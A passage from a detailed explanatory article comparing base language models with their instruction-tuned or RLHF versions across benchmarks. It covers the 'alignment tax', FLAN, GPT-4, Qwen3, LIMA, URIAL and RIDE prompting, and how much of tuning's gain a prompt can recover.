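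Another complication is that the researchers listed the answer options in the prompt for multiple-choice questions, which raised the scores of large models and lowered those of small ones. They call the resulting impression that ability appears suddenly at a certain size "arguably misleading". The format was the same before and after RLHF, so it cannot produce a bonus by itself. But a small model that is close to guessing has little room to show an improvement, and a large model that has just learned to follow instructions may benefit most from a list of options.

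The paper puts the change from tax to bonus at about 10 billion parameters. This figure is rough because the series has no model between 2.7B and 13B.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The closest later attempt found nearly the opposite pattern. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, used the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data to train open models with 160 million to 20 billion parameters. They tested them zero-shot on six of the same seven benchmarks, leaving out MMLU. Most of the models had supervised fine-tuning on the responses that crowdworkers preferred before reinforcement learning. They also trained versions of the two largest models with reinforcement learning alone, which is closer to Anthropic's recipe. The averages below are calculated from their scores on the individual tests.

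| Model size | Base model (%) | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning (%) | Reinforcement learning only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 23.0 | 22.5 | – |
| 1.4B | 32.5 | 28.9 | – |
| 6.9B | 40.7 | 33.7 | 41.9 |
| 20B | 48.5 | 38.3 | 46.8 |

After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the tax grew from half a point for the smallest model to about ten points for the largest. Almost all of it was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and Havrilla and colleagues conclude that this stage causes the tax, rather than reinforcement learning. In the 20B model, fine-tuning cut the TriviaQA score from 25.9% to 4.1%. Such a large drop after one pass over a set of chat responses looks more like a change in how the model answers than a loss of most of its general knowledge, although the scores alone are not enough to tell.

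Reinforcement learning alone produced a small bonus at 6.9B and a small tax at 20B. The 20B model improved on four of the six tests, but lost 10 points on Lambada and 3 on TriviaQA. These results agree with Anthropic's finding that RLHF need not lower a large model's scores much, but they do not reproduce a bonus that appears only above a certain size. The experiment differs from Anthropic's in several ways, including its base models and lack of harmlessness data.

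Evidence from other studies is indirect. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports a substantial tax on a 3B model, and the tax grew as the reward rose. This fits Anthropic's results for small models, but results from a single model size cannot show a trend. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared sizes in three recent families of open models and found that the tax shrinks as models grow. However, it defines the tax as the extra distance that instruction tuning puts between a model's uncertainty and that of professional writers, so the finding is only weak evidence about test scores. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reviewed how alignment changes with scale and cited only the two Anthropic studies as relating the alignment tax to model size.

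## Base and post-trained scores in technical reports

Google researchers had already found in 2021 that instruction tuning, a simpler method than RLHF, helped large models and hurt small ones. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137B base model called LaMDA-PT on a large collection of language tasks and named the result FLAN. On types of task left out of the training, tuning raised average scores at 68B and 137B but lowered them at 8B and below. Their tentative explanation is that learning roughly 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity.

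FLAN's training consisted almost entirely of instructions and answers for ordinary language tasks. Developers have since published base and post-trained scores for much stronger models, but they also trained those models extensively on reasoning during post-training.

### Instruction tuning on held-out tasks

Wei and colleagues collected 62 existing datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment and question answering. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turn an example into an instruction. They held out whole clusters because a model trained to translate German would probably do better on French for that reason alone. For each cluster they tested, such as translation, they trained a separate version of FLAN on other clusters only.

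The table gives some of the results. The translation and sentiment rows are averages over the datasets. In StoryCloze, the model has to choose the right ending to a short story, and in ANLI it has to judge whether one statement follows from another.

| Task | Base, no examples | FLAN, no examples | Base, with examples | FLAN, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, six directions (BLEU) | 10.0 | 31.0 | 31.7 | 33.0 |
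| TriviaQA (% correct) | 18.4 | 55.0 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Sentiment, four datasets (% correct) | 63.5 | 88.6 | 82.1 | 89.0 |
| StoryCloze (% correct) | 79.5 | 92.2 | 83.7 | 93.3 |
| ANLI, first round (% correct) | 39.6 | 47.7 | 39.0 | 44.2 |

Tuning raised the translation score by 21 points when the prompt had no examples, but by only 1.3 points when it did. TriviaQA shows the same pattern, so on these two tasks the base model already had nearly all of the ability, and tuning made it available without examples. On StoryCloze and ANLI, FLAN kept most of its lead when both models had examples. That could be a real gain in ability, but the two models got different prompts. The base model had prompts written for GPT-3 and at most ten examples, while FLAN had instructions, up to 16 examples and, on tasks like these, a list of the possible answers.

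Another experiment by Wei and colleagues gives better evidence that prompting does not explain all of the gain. Instead of writing a prompt, they trained one, made of ten strings of numbers placed before the question and adjusted to get the best answers without changing the model's weights. They did this for both FLAN and the base model, again keeping related tasks out of FLAN's training. FLAN scored higher in every case, often by more than 10% when only 32 training examples were available, so an optimised prompt of this length did not close the gap.

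"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" also tested whether FLAN's gain came from the instructions or simply from practice at language tasks. Models trained on the same data without instructions, or with only the dataset's name before each example, did substantially worse on held-out tasks. The gain therefore depended on learning to follow instructions. Instructions added little when the task was already to continue a text, and FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tests of common sense and pronoun reference.

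A large open collaboration ran a similar experiment at about the same time. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tuned an 11B model on 39 datasets to produce T0. They held out four types of task at once, and T0 outperformed its base model on all 11 datasets in those categories. Unlike the FLAN team, they gave both models identical prompts. This is fairer in one sense, but the base model had to handle instructions it had never been trained to follow.

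Instructions can even lower a tuned model's score. On the passage-continuation test HellaSwag, T0's median score was 33.65% with instructions in the prompt and 57.93% without them. Sanh and colleagues also found gains in a model of only 3 billion parameters, well below the size at which FLAN's method started to help. They suggest that a different kind of pretraining and more varied prompts may explain this. The size at which a tax becomes a bonus evidently depends on how the model is trained, which is another reason not to give much weight to the figure of 10 billion from Anthropic's models.

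Google later scaled the method up with Flan-PaLM, a 540B model tuned on about 1,800 tasks, which beat its base model by 9.4% on average, according to the survey *Large Language Models*. Its training data also included worked reasoning, so part of that gain may come from practice at reasoning and not from following instructions. High scores on such tasks did not make a model popular with users. OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT nearly four times in five over versions of GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN and T0 data.

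### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

GPT-4's alignment tax on exam questions was close to zero. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model and the RLHF model scored about the same on average on multiple-choice questions from exams written for people. OpenAI concludes that the model's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF does not significantly affect it.

Multiple-choice questions suit a base model because it only has to give the right letter the highest probability. The comparison leaves out essays and other free answers, which would have put the base model at more of a disadvantage. It is still useful evidence about knowledge because it removes most of the advantage that a tuned model gets from answering in the right form. OpenAI was also willing to advertise the base model's abilities, since the standard benchmark results in the report, including 86.4% on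 MMLU, come from the base model with few-shot prompts.

TruthfulQA gave a very different result. OpenAI used a version in which the model chooses between statements. For example, when asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, it has to choose "yes" over the familiar proverb. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better at this than GPT-3.5, the previous model, but after RLHF GPT-4 was far ahead. RLHF probably made the model less inclined to pick a statement just because people often repeat it, rather than teaching it many new facts, since it had made no difference to exam scores. OpenAI notes that it did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

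RLHF also had a cost that accuracy does not show. A model is well calibrated if the probability it gives its answers matches how often they are right, so that answers given 80% probability are correct about 80% of the time. Researchers usually measure this by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence and averaging the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b*, and *N* is the total number of answers. A model that gives its chosen letter 70% probability on every question and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero. If training raises those probabilities to 95% without changing the choices, its accuracy stays at 70% but its calibration error rises to 25 points. On part of MMLU, OpenAI found that the base model was highly calibrated and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse.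 This makes the model's probabilities less reliable for deciding when to trust an answer, even though the exam scores are the same.

### Qwen3: two modes and several sizes of gain

Newer reports often use different tests for base and post-trained models, which makes it awkward to subtract one score from the other. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models from Alibaba with up to 235 billion parameters. It evaluates the base models on 15 tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and languages, none of which measures instruction following. Its headline results for the largest post-trained model come from five other tests: two mathematics competitions, two programming tests and a test of using software tools.

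Knowledge tests allow a closer comparison of base and post-trained scores. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), about Alibaba's later models that also read images, lists post-trained scores for two of the same Qwen3 models. The table shows these beside the base scores. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, MMLU-Pro is a harder version with more answer options, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

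| Model and test | Base, five examples (%) | Post-trained, thinking off (%) | Post-trained, thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Redux | 83.4 | 85.7 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 65.5 | 71.9 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 49.5 | 54.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MMLU-Redux | 81.2 | 84.1 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MMLU-Pro | 61.5 | 69.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPQA | 43.9 | 54.8 | 65.8 |

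Every row shows a negative tax, but its size depends on whether the model reasons at length before it answers. Qwen3 can run with this thinking on or off, using the same weights. On MMLU-Pro, the 32B model gains 6.4 points over the base model with thinking off and 13.6 with it on. On GPQA, the gains are 5.1 and 18.9. So for this model, more than half of the larger gain on each test comes from letting the model write more before it answers.

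The smaller gains are less certain. Qwen3's base scores on GPQA seem to come from Diamond, the test's hardest subset, because they all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of its 198 questions. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a 5-point gain could be partly luck.

The July 2025 update of the 30B model includes an instruct version with no thinking mode. It scored 78.4% on MMLU-Pro and 70.4% on GPQA, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, while the original scored 69.1% and 54.8% with thinking off. If both started from the same base model, as their names suggest, the new round of post-training raised the "alignment bonus" on GPQA from 11 points to 26. That gain more likely came from better training in science and reasoning than from a large improvement in alignment.

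### What else changes between the two scores

A base model's score can differ between evaluations by more than most of the gains in the table. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) includes its own tests of Qwen3 base models, and some of the scores are far from those reported by Alibaba's Qwen Team. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 35.5% on MMLU-Pro, against 50.6% in the Qwen Team's tests with five examples. In mathematics, the same model scored higher than the Qwen Team reported, with 70.8% on MATH-500, a sample of the larger MATH test, against 54.1% on MATH with four examples. The 1.7B model's scores differ in the same directions and by about as much.

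One set-up was better for mathematics and the other for knowledge, so no single correction would fix both scores. Comparing a new assistant with the lower MMLU-Pro score rather than the higher one would add 15 points to its apparent gain. The gap was wider on GPQA Diamond, where the scores were 14.6% and 36.9%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many responses in the lower-scoring test probably contained no answer the grader could use.

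A low base score can be a sign that a model has trouble taking the test. In the Qwen Team's comparison, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 26.3% on GPQA, barely better than guessing, but 52.9% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets about 10%. GPQA may simply be too hard for it. But if a post-trained version scored 40%, much of the improvement might come from learning how to work through such a question and give an answer.

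Post-training also includes much that is not alignment training. The largest Qwen3 models go through four stages. They first get supervised fine-tuning on long solutions written by an earlier reasoning model, then practise solving 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The third stage teaches them to work with thinking on or off. The Qwen Team uses broad reinforcement learning, on more than 20 tasks including instruction following, only in the last stage. The largest model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had already risen from 70.1% to 85.1% during the second stage.

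Smaller Qwen3 models are trained by distillation, in which a small model trains on a larger model's answers or is trained to match the probabilities the larger model assigns to each token. The Qwen Team found that this gave better results than the four stages of post-training and needed a tenth of the computing time. Distillation also makes it harder to interpret comparisons between a small assistant and its base model. If the assistant correctly answers factual questions that its base model could not, the knowledge may have come from the larger model rather than from the small model's alignment.

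Such methods also affect the base models. The Qwen Team used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of pretraining text, including textbooks, instructions, and questions with answers. This may help explain why *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports a score of 49.2% for Qwen3-4B-Base on IFEval, a test of following instructions that a program can check. Alignment training has less to add to a base model that already follows about half of its instructions than it had to add to GPT-3.

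### Practice at the test format

Models can also do better on a test by training on the kind of question it uses. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating, where the test questions end up in the training data. Developers may train on the kind of question a test uses by putting question-and-answer templates into pretraining, or by choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. GPT-4 is a clear case, since OpenAI disclosed that it included part of the GSM8K training set in the model's pretraining data.

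To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They fitted the scores with this formula:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

*C* is the compute used in pretraining, *r* is the score from guessing, and *c* is the point where models start to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, and ε is random error. The parameter of interest, θ, is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

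Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same additional training and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the training, and some that had scored at chance level improved by more than ten points.

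Fine-tuning copies of older models on this data also produced the gap. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training both groups further on the same data almost removed the difference.

The results on ARC and HellaSwag don't fit another possible explanation for the newer models' lead, that they had memorised the questions. On these benchmarks, newer models had no advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities of whole answers, but they did when the researchers listed the same answers as options and asked for a choice. Memorising the questions should have helped with both methods, whereas practice at multiple choice would help only with the second.

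An assistant usually has more practice at answering questions than its base model, so its lead may come from that practice. Fine-tuning both on the same task data before comparing them would correct for this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did similar experiments with 36 instruction and chat models and found much the same pattern, but they compared newer models with older ones, so we can't tell from their results how much of an assistant's lead over its own base model would remain. I would have guessed not much on multiple-choice tests, but FLAN kept its lead even when both models had trained prompts.

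### Base and instruct models given the same examples

*Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) removes one of these differences by giving the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model the same worked examples. It tests a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model on detecting online posts and search results that advertise illegal goods and services, such as drugs, weapons or forged documents. For each text to be classified, the prompt includes the 32 labelled examples closest to it in meaning.

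The instruction-tuned version had a higher F1 score in all three families. F1 here combines the share of flagged texts that were illicit with the share of illicit texts that the model caught. Llama and Mistral improved clearly, and Qwen improved noticeably from a lower starting point. Thirty-two well-chosen examples should make the task and answer format clear, so this result is evidence against the idea that examples can always replace tuning. With Anthropic's 2022 models, a few examples were enough to remove the average gain from tuning on language tests.

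Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to instruction-tuned models keeping more closely to the labels they are told to use. This matters a great deal in classification, where a sensible answer in the wrong words may count as an error. They still had to drop a small instruction-tuned Gemma model from the study because it failed to give a permitted label in up to 59% of cases. Their F1 scores do not distinguish between texts the base models misjudged and those for which they only gave an unusable label. The task is also narrow, and the instruct models had been through all of their developers' other post-training, a difference that no choice of examples can remove.

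## Ease of use, and how much of it a prompt can supply

Ease of use means how reliably a model does what an ordinary request asks when the person asking knows nothing about how language models work. In the test on illicit posts, a model could understand a text and still lose the point because it didn't follow instructions and answered with a label that was not on the list. Aligned models are much easier to use than their base models, but a good prompt can give a base model much of the same ease of use without any training.

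### Instructions that a program can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, which leaves little room for argument about whether a model obeyed them. Examples include a minimum number of words, a ban on commas and a reply entirely in capitals. Their test, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with at least one such instruction. In one prompt, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, giving the name, place and year as numbered items in under 487 words.

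GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions, but it followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. Under the strict scoring used for these figures, a model fails an instruction if it puts a required closing line in bold. A looser check also tests versions of the response without its asterisks, first line or last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. This raised GPT-4's score per prompt to 79.3%. However, the looser check may wrongly pass an answer that is too long, because removing the first line can bring it under the limit. Both checks test only form, so a response that credited the ice rink to the wrong person would pass.

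*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports no IFEval scores for base models because they have no chat template, the set of markers that shows a tuned model where the user's message ends. Testers can instead write the instruction as plain text, and Qwen3-4B-Base scored 49.2% in one such test. A fine-tuned model of about the same size, described in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), averaged only 31.3%. So tuning is a poor guide to which of two models will score higher unless they share their pretraining.

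*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* also shows how quickly base models can learn to follow checkable instructions. After reinforcement learning on such instructions, three base models scored between 70% and 88% on IFEval. Their post-trained counterparts had scored between 62% and 81% before the same training. After it, they scored only 1 to 4 points above the trained base models, so ordinary post-training gave them little lasting advantage on this test.

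### Answers judged in pairs

Most requests have no checkable answer, so researchers often ask a strong language model to choose between two responses. AlpacaEval does this for 805 prompts and reports a win rate. A length-controlled version corrects for such judges' tendency to favour long answers.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that, on this version, the base model Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of comparisons with its own instruction-tuned copy, and the base model OLMo-7B won 4.7%. The researchers did the tuning themselves with a small set of example answers, so the models in each pair differ only in that training.

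A 2.4% win rate is a gap of about 644 points on the rating scale used earlier for InstructGPT, compared with about 301 between InstructGPT and plain GPT-3. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an automatic judge is probably more consistent than human judges.

In the same experiment, the researchers trained other copies on the answers alone, without the instructions that the answers responded to. These copies still won about 43% of comparisons with the fully tuned models. This suggests that the base models already had much of the ability to match answers to requests, but lacked a strong tendency to write answers.

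Automatic judges can be fooled. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* cites an experiment (He et al., 2024) in which a "null model" that gives every prompt the same irrelevant response got top scores on AlpacaEval and other automatically judged tests. Nobody designed the Llama and OLMo models to exploit the judge, so a fooled judge is unlikely to explain a gap as large as theirs. The experiment gives more reason to distrust small differences.

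*Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) compared blends of a base model and its instruct version, in different proportions, on AlpacaEval. The pure instruct model usually had the highest win rate. But when the prompt contained worked examples of a task, a less tuned blend always did best. The best choice of model may therefore depend on whether the user supplies examples.

### Arenas and studies with people

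Public arenas such as Chatbot Arena replace the automatic judge with volunteers. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site turns the votes into ratings with a formula like the one for InstructGPT. The main advantage is that people judge answers to questions they wanted to ask. But arenas compare assistants with each other, so their rankings don't measure what any assistant gained over its base model. To measure that, the site would have to enter both versions and pass the visitor's words to each without adding examples.

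Studies with paid judges have their own limits. The contractors who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 compared a tuned model with a base model, but they judged single answers to prompts that other people had written. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own requests, but even the weakest model they compared was a distilled assistant, not a base model. Such studies show which answer people prefer, but not how many attempts a person needs to get a usable result or how often the person gives up. To measure that, researchers would have to give people both a base model and its chat version for tasks of their own, and record whether they finished those tasks.

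### LIMA: a thousand examples

If a little training can change a model's usefulness this much, the base model probably had most of the necessary ability already. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that nearly everything a model knows and can do comes from pretraining, and that alignment only determines which style of text it gives users. A base model can write exam papers, forum quarrels or helpful replies, and on this view alignment mainly teaches it to write the helpful replies.

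"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Of these, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant.

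Crowd workers then compared the result, LIMA, with five other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46% and that of Google's Bard in 58%. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These percentages include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time.

The comparison with Alpaca 65B is a more useful test of the hypothesis, because Alpaca started from the same LLaMA model and had 52,000 training examples. People preferred LIMA's answers, so a small set of careful examples worked better than a much larger set of ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues found the same in smaller experiments, where filtering the training answers for quality raised a 7B model's score by half a point on a six-point scale.

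The study compared LIMA only with five other tuned models, so it doesn't measure a gain over the base model. It also found that a thousand examples were too few in some areas. Only 13 of the examples dealt with harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. LIMA handled longer conversations much better after the researchers added 30 example dialogues.

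*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found a further exception, in which training on small, well-chosen subsets improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset gave better results on IFEval. Models seem to need broad training to follow exact instructions, even if they don't need it to write in a pleasant and informative style.

Critics also object to the hypothesis itself. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that results like LIMA's show only that simple methods can align a model to some degree, and leave open how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, so supporters had offered different kinds of evidence, including how few examples a model needs,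 how few parameters have to change, and how much a prompt alone can achieve. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs a task.

### URIAL: a prompt instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing models one token at a time. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer a question by choosing its most probable token at each position. They then gave the base model the question and the answer up to that position, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

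Across 1,000 prompts, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", apologies and refusals. The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried the facts of the answer. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

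These percentages make the change look smaller than it is. In a 200-token answer, the base model would have ranked a different token first in about 45 places, and in about 16 of those the chat model's choice was outside its top three. The test also has the base model always continue from the chat model's text, so a disagreement never affects what follows. If the base model had written the answer itself, it might have opened with another question and never reached the facts. A single token such as "cannot" can also turn help into a refusal. The result is good evidence that the base model had the knowledge, but weaker evidence that tuning made little difference to the answer as a whole.

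A suitable opening may achieve much of what tuning does. In one example, the base model could write the whole answer fluently once it was given the words "Thank you for asking! The" to continue from. Lin and colleagues developed this idea into URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens. It begins with rules for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three questions with example answers. The answers are friendly, use numbered lists where helpful, and end with a summary. One politely declines to help torture a friend who stole some money.

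The test of URIAL used a set of 1,000 prompts called just-eval-instruct. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to harmful requests for safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 across all six measures with a plain prompt, 4.33 with URIAL and 4.47 after Meta's alignment training. Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with URIAL, while its chat version scored 4.67, and Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, while its chat version scored 4.44.

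The style of the examples mattered a great deal. Ordinary examples with short, plain answers raised Llama-2-7B's score only to 3.18. A better prompt might therefore have closed much more of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT than the few-shot text that closed about half of it.

Lin and colleagues also found cases where tuning had made a model worse. Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the instruct version answered that it had not. The chat version of Llama-2-70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. Even so, the researchers do not recommend replacing tuning everywhere, and say it may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

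### RIDE and the choice of opponent

A later prompt beat Mistral's instruct model by a wider margin. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured how much each of many possible examples improved a base model's answers, then had GPT-4o rewrite the best ones in styles that had worked well. They searched for good combinations of three examples, which produced three prompts. One contains only informative answers, and the other two each replace one of these with an answer to a harmful request.

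With these prompts, Mistral-7B scored up to 4.60 out of 5 on just-eval-instruct, compared with 4.03 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. On AlpacaEval's questions, scored on the same 1-to-5 scale, it reached 4.56, compared with 4.09 for the instruct model. The results were closer on MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10 and includes a follow-up to every question. Only the prompt without a harmful request beat the instruct model there, by 6.74 to 6.59. That prompt was also the least safe of the three, scoring 4.13 for safety on just-eval-instruct, compared with 4.89 for the best of the others.

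Part of the lead may come from longer answers. With the RIDE prompts, Mistral-7B's answers averaged 253 to 305 words on just-eval-instruct, while Lin and colleagues measured an average of 155 for the instruct model on much the same questions. Hua and colleagues note that the prompts that produced the longest answers did not always score highest, but they do not correct their scores for length as AlpacaEval does.

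The early Mistral instruct model that RIDE beat was also rather weak, and Hua and colleagues suggest that it may not have had any dedicated alignment training. Mistral later released a second version of both the base and instruct models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports that the new instruct model scored 7.64 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.27 for the new base model with URIAL. The paper also reports a score of 6.85 for the early instruct model, while Hua and colleagues report 6.59. That difference of 0.26 is larger than RIDE's lead of 0.15.

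### Where prompts fall short of tuning

Zhao and colleagues compared base models prompted with URIAL to their official instruct versions in nine pairs, and the instruct version had the higher MT-Bench average in every pair. On first questions alone, the base model with URIAL scored higher in two pairs, Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. OpenAI gave the researchers access to the base version of GPT-4. With URIAL, it scored 7.96 on first questions, only a point below the released GPT-4, but it scored 5.04 on follow-up questions, compared with 9.03 for the released model.

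Some of that weakness comes from the prompt, because URIAL's examples all stop after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B three more examples that included follow-ups, its score on second questions rose from 5.31 to 6.71, still below the instruct version's 7.73.

Part of URIAL's success also comes from the settings used to generate text. Lin and colleagues had the model always pick the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. Under these settings, the second Mistral-7B base model scored 6.61 on first questions with no prompt and 7.00 with URIAL. Without a prompt, the base model did much worse at some other settings, especially higher temperatures, while the instruct model scored about the same at every setting. The instruct model is therefore much safer for someone who doesn't adjust the settings.

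Zhao and colleagues changed the examples in URIAL's prompt to see what a base model learns from them. When they kept only the answers, the second version of Mistral-7B scored almost as well as with the full prompt. This resembles the result for models that learned to follow instructions from answers alone. Keeping only the questions was worse than giving no examples. When the researchers matched the answers to the wrong questions, scores fell well below those of the plain base model, so the examples do not work by style alone.

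Scores on first questions stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples and did not reach those of the instruct models. Searching for the best examples to add worked better. Three examples chosen this way raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the instruct version.

Zhao and colleagues then compared putting examples in the prompt with training on the same examples. For the second Mistral-7B, the two methods scored nearly equally on first questions with up to 50 examples, but only training kept improving with more. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and training needed at least 2,000 to catch up. Training was better on follow-up questions for both models, even though none of the examples contained one. A small amount of tuning therefore works about as well as a prompt for a single answer, but carries over better to situations the examples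 did not cover.

### A worked example in Basque

Nearly all these tests were in English, which dominates the pretraining data of most models. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, extended the comparison to Spanish, French and Basque, and to models with as few as 1 billion parameters. For Basque they used Latxa 3.1 8B, a version of Llama adapted to the language, and they translated URIAL's examples and corrected the translations by hand. GPT-4 again scored the answers from 1 to 5.

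Averaged over the five scores other than safety, the plain base model got 2.98, the base model with URIAL 3.99 and the instruct model 4.57. The share of the gap that the prompt recovers is

(3.99 − 2.98) / (4.57 − 2.98) = 1.01 / 1.59 ≈ 64%

Tuning adds the remaining 0.58 points for someone who already has the prompt. Depth lagged furthest behind. URIAL raised it from 2.30 to 3.55, against 4.44 for the instruct model, but the base model had started further behind on depth than on any other quality. Engagement came closest to the instruct model, with the prompt recovering 87% of the gap, compared with 54% to 59% for the other four qualities. Three sample answers evidently convey a friendly tone better than thoroughness or accuracy.

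The same calculation gives very different results for other models. The first two rows of the table use Lin and colleagues' scores, and the rest use Ponce and Etchegoyhen's.

| Model and language | Plain base | Base with URIAL | Tuned version | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, English | 3.16 | 4.34 | 4.36 | 99% |
| Llama 2 70B, English | 3.70 | 4.69 | 4.60 | 111% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 34% |
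| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 3.10 | 3.75 | 4.45 | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, English | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 32% |
| EuroLLM 9B, French | 3.06 | 4.12 | 4.43 | 77% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, English | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 80% |
| Latxa 3.1 8B, Basque | 2.98 | 3.99 | 4.57 | 64% |

The share of a tuned model's advantage that a prompt can recover depends as much on the model as on the prompt. EuroLLM's instruct versions had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, and URIAL recovered more than three quarters of their advantage. The newer Llama instruct models had both, and URIAL recovered a third to a half. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest preference training as a likely reason for the difference. But URIAL matched Llama 2's chat models, which also had preference training, so the quality of that training must matter too.

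Average scores can hide unusable answers. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.2 1B wrote unrequested code in 19% of its answers, and nearly 5% ran on to the length limit. URIAL almost eliminated the unrequested code but raised the share of answers that reached the limit to 13.4%. None of the instruct version's answers reached the limit, and only 0.5% contained unrequested code.

### Who has the prompt

Whether the base model "could do it all along" matters less to most users than whether it does it when they ask. The gain from tuning therefore depends on who is using the model:

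practical gain = tuned model's score − score this person gets from the base model

The difference between the two models is 1.59 points for a Basque speaker who just types a question, and 0.58 for someone who has URIAL and the right settings. Neither model's weights change between the two cases.

Few people could write such a prompt, because they would need to know that a base model continues documents, that it copies the style of sample answers more readily than it follows rules, and that it may need a repetition penalty. RIDE found its prompts through an automated search, with another language model as judge. The best number of examples also varied in Ponce and Etchegoyhen's tests. Twelve worked best for the medium-sized models in English, while 24 made EuroLLM 1.7B collapse, probably because the examples did not fit in its context window.

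A developer could write the prompt once and build it into an application, so that users never see it. This would give users most of what the prompt can supply. The prompt takes up about a thousand tokens of context, though the developer can store the computation for those tokens and reuse it. The prompt would still not supply the gains in depth, in follow-up questions and in getting small models to stop when they should, not counting any difference in how well the two versions cope with rewording.

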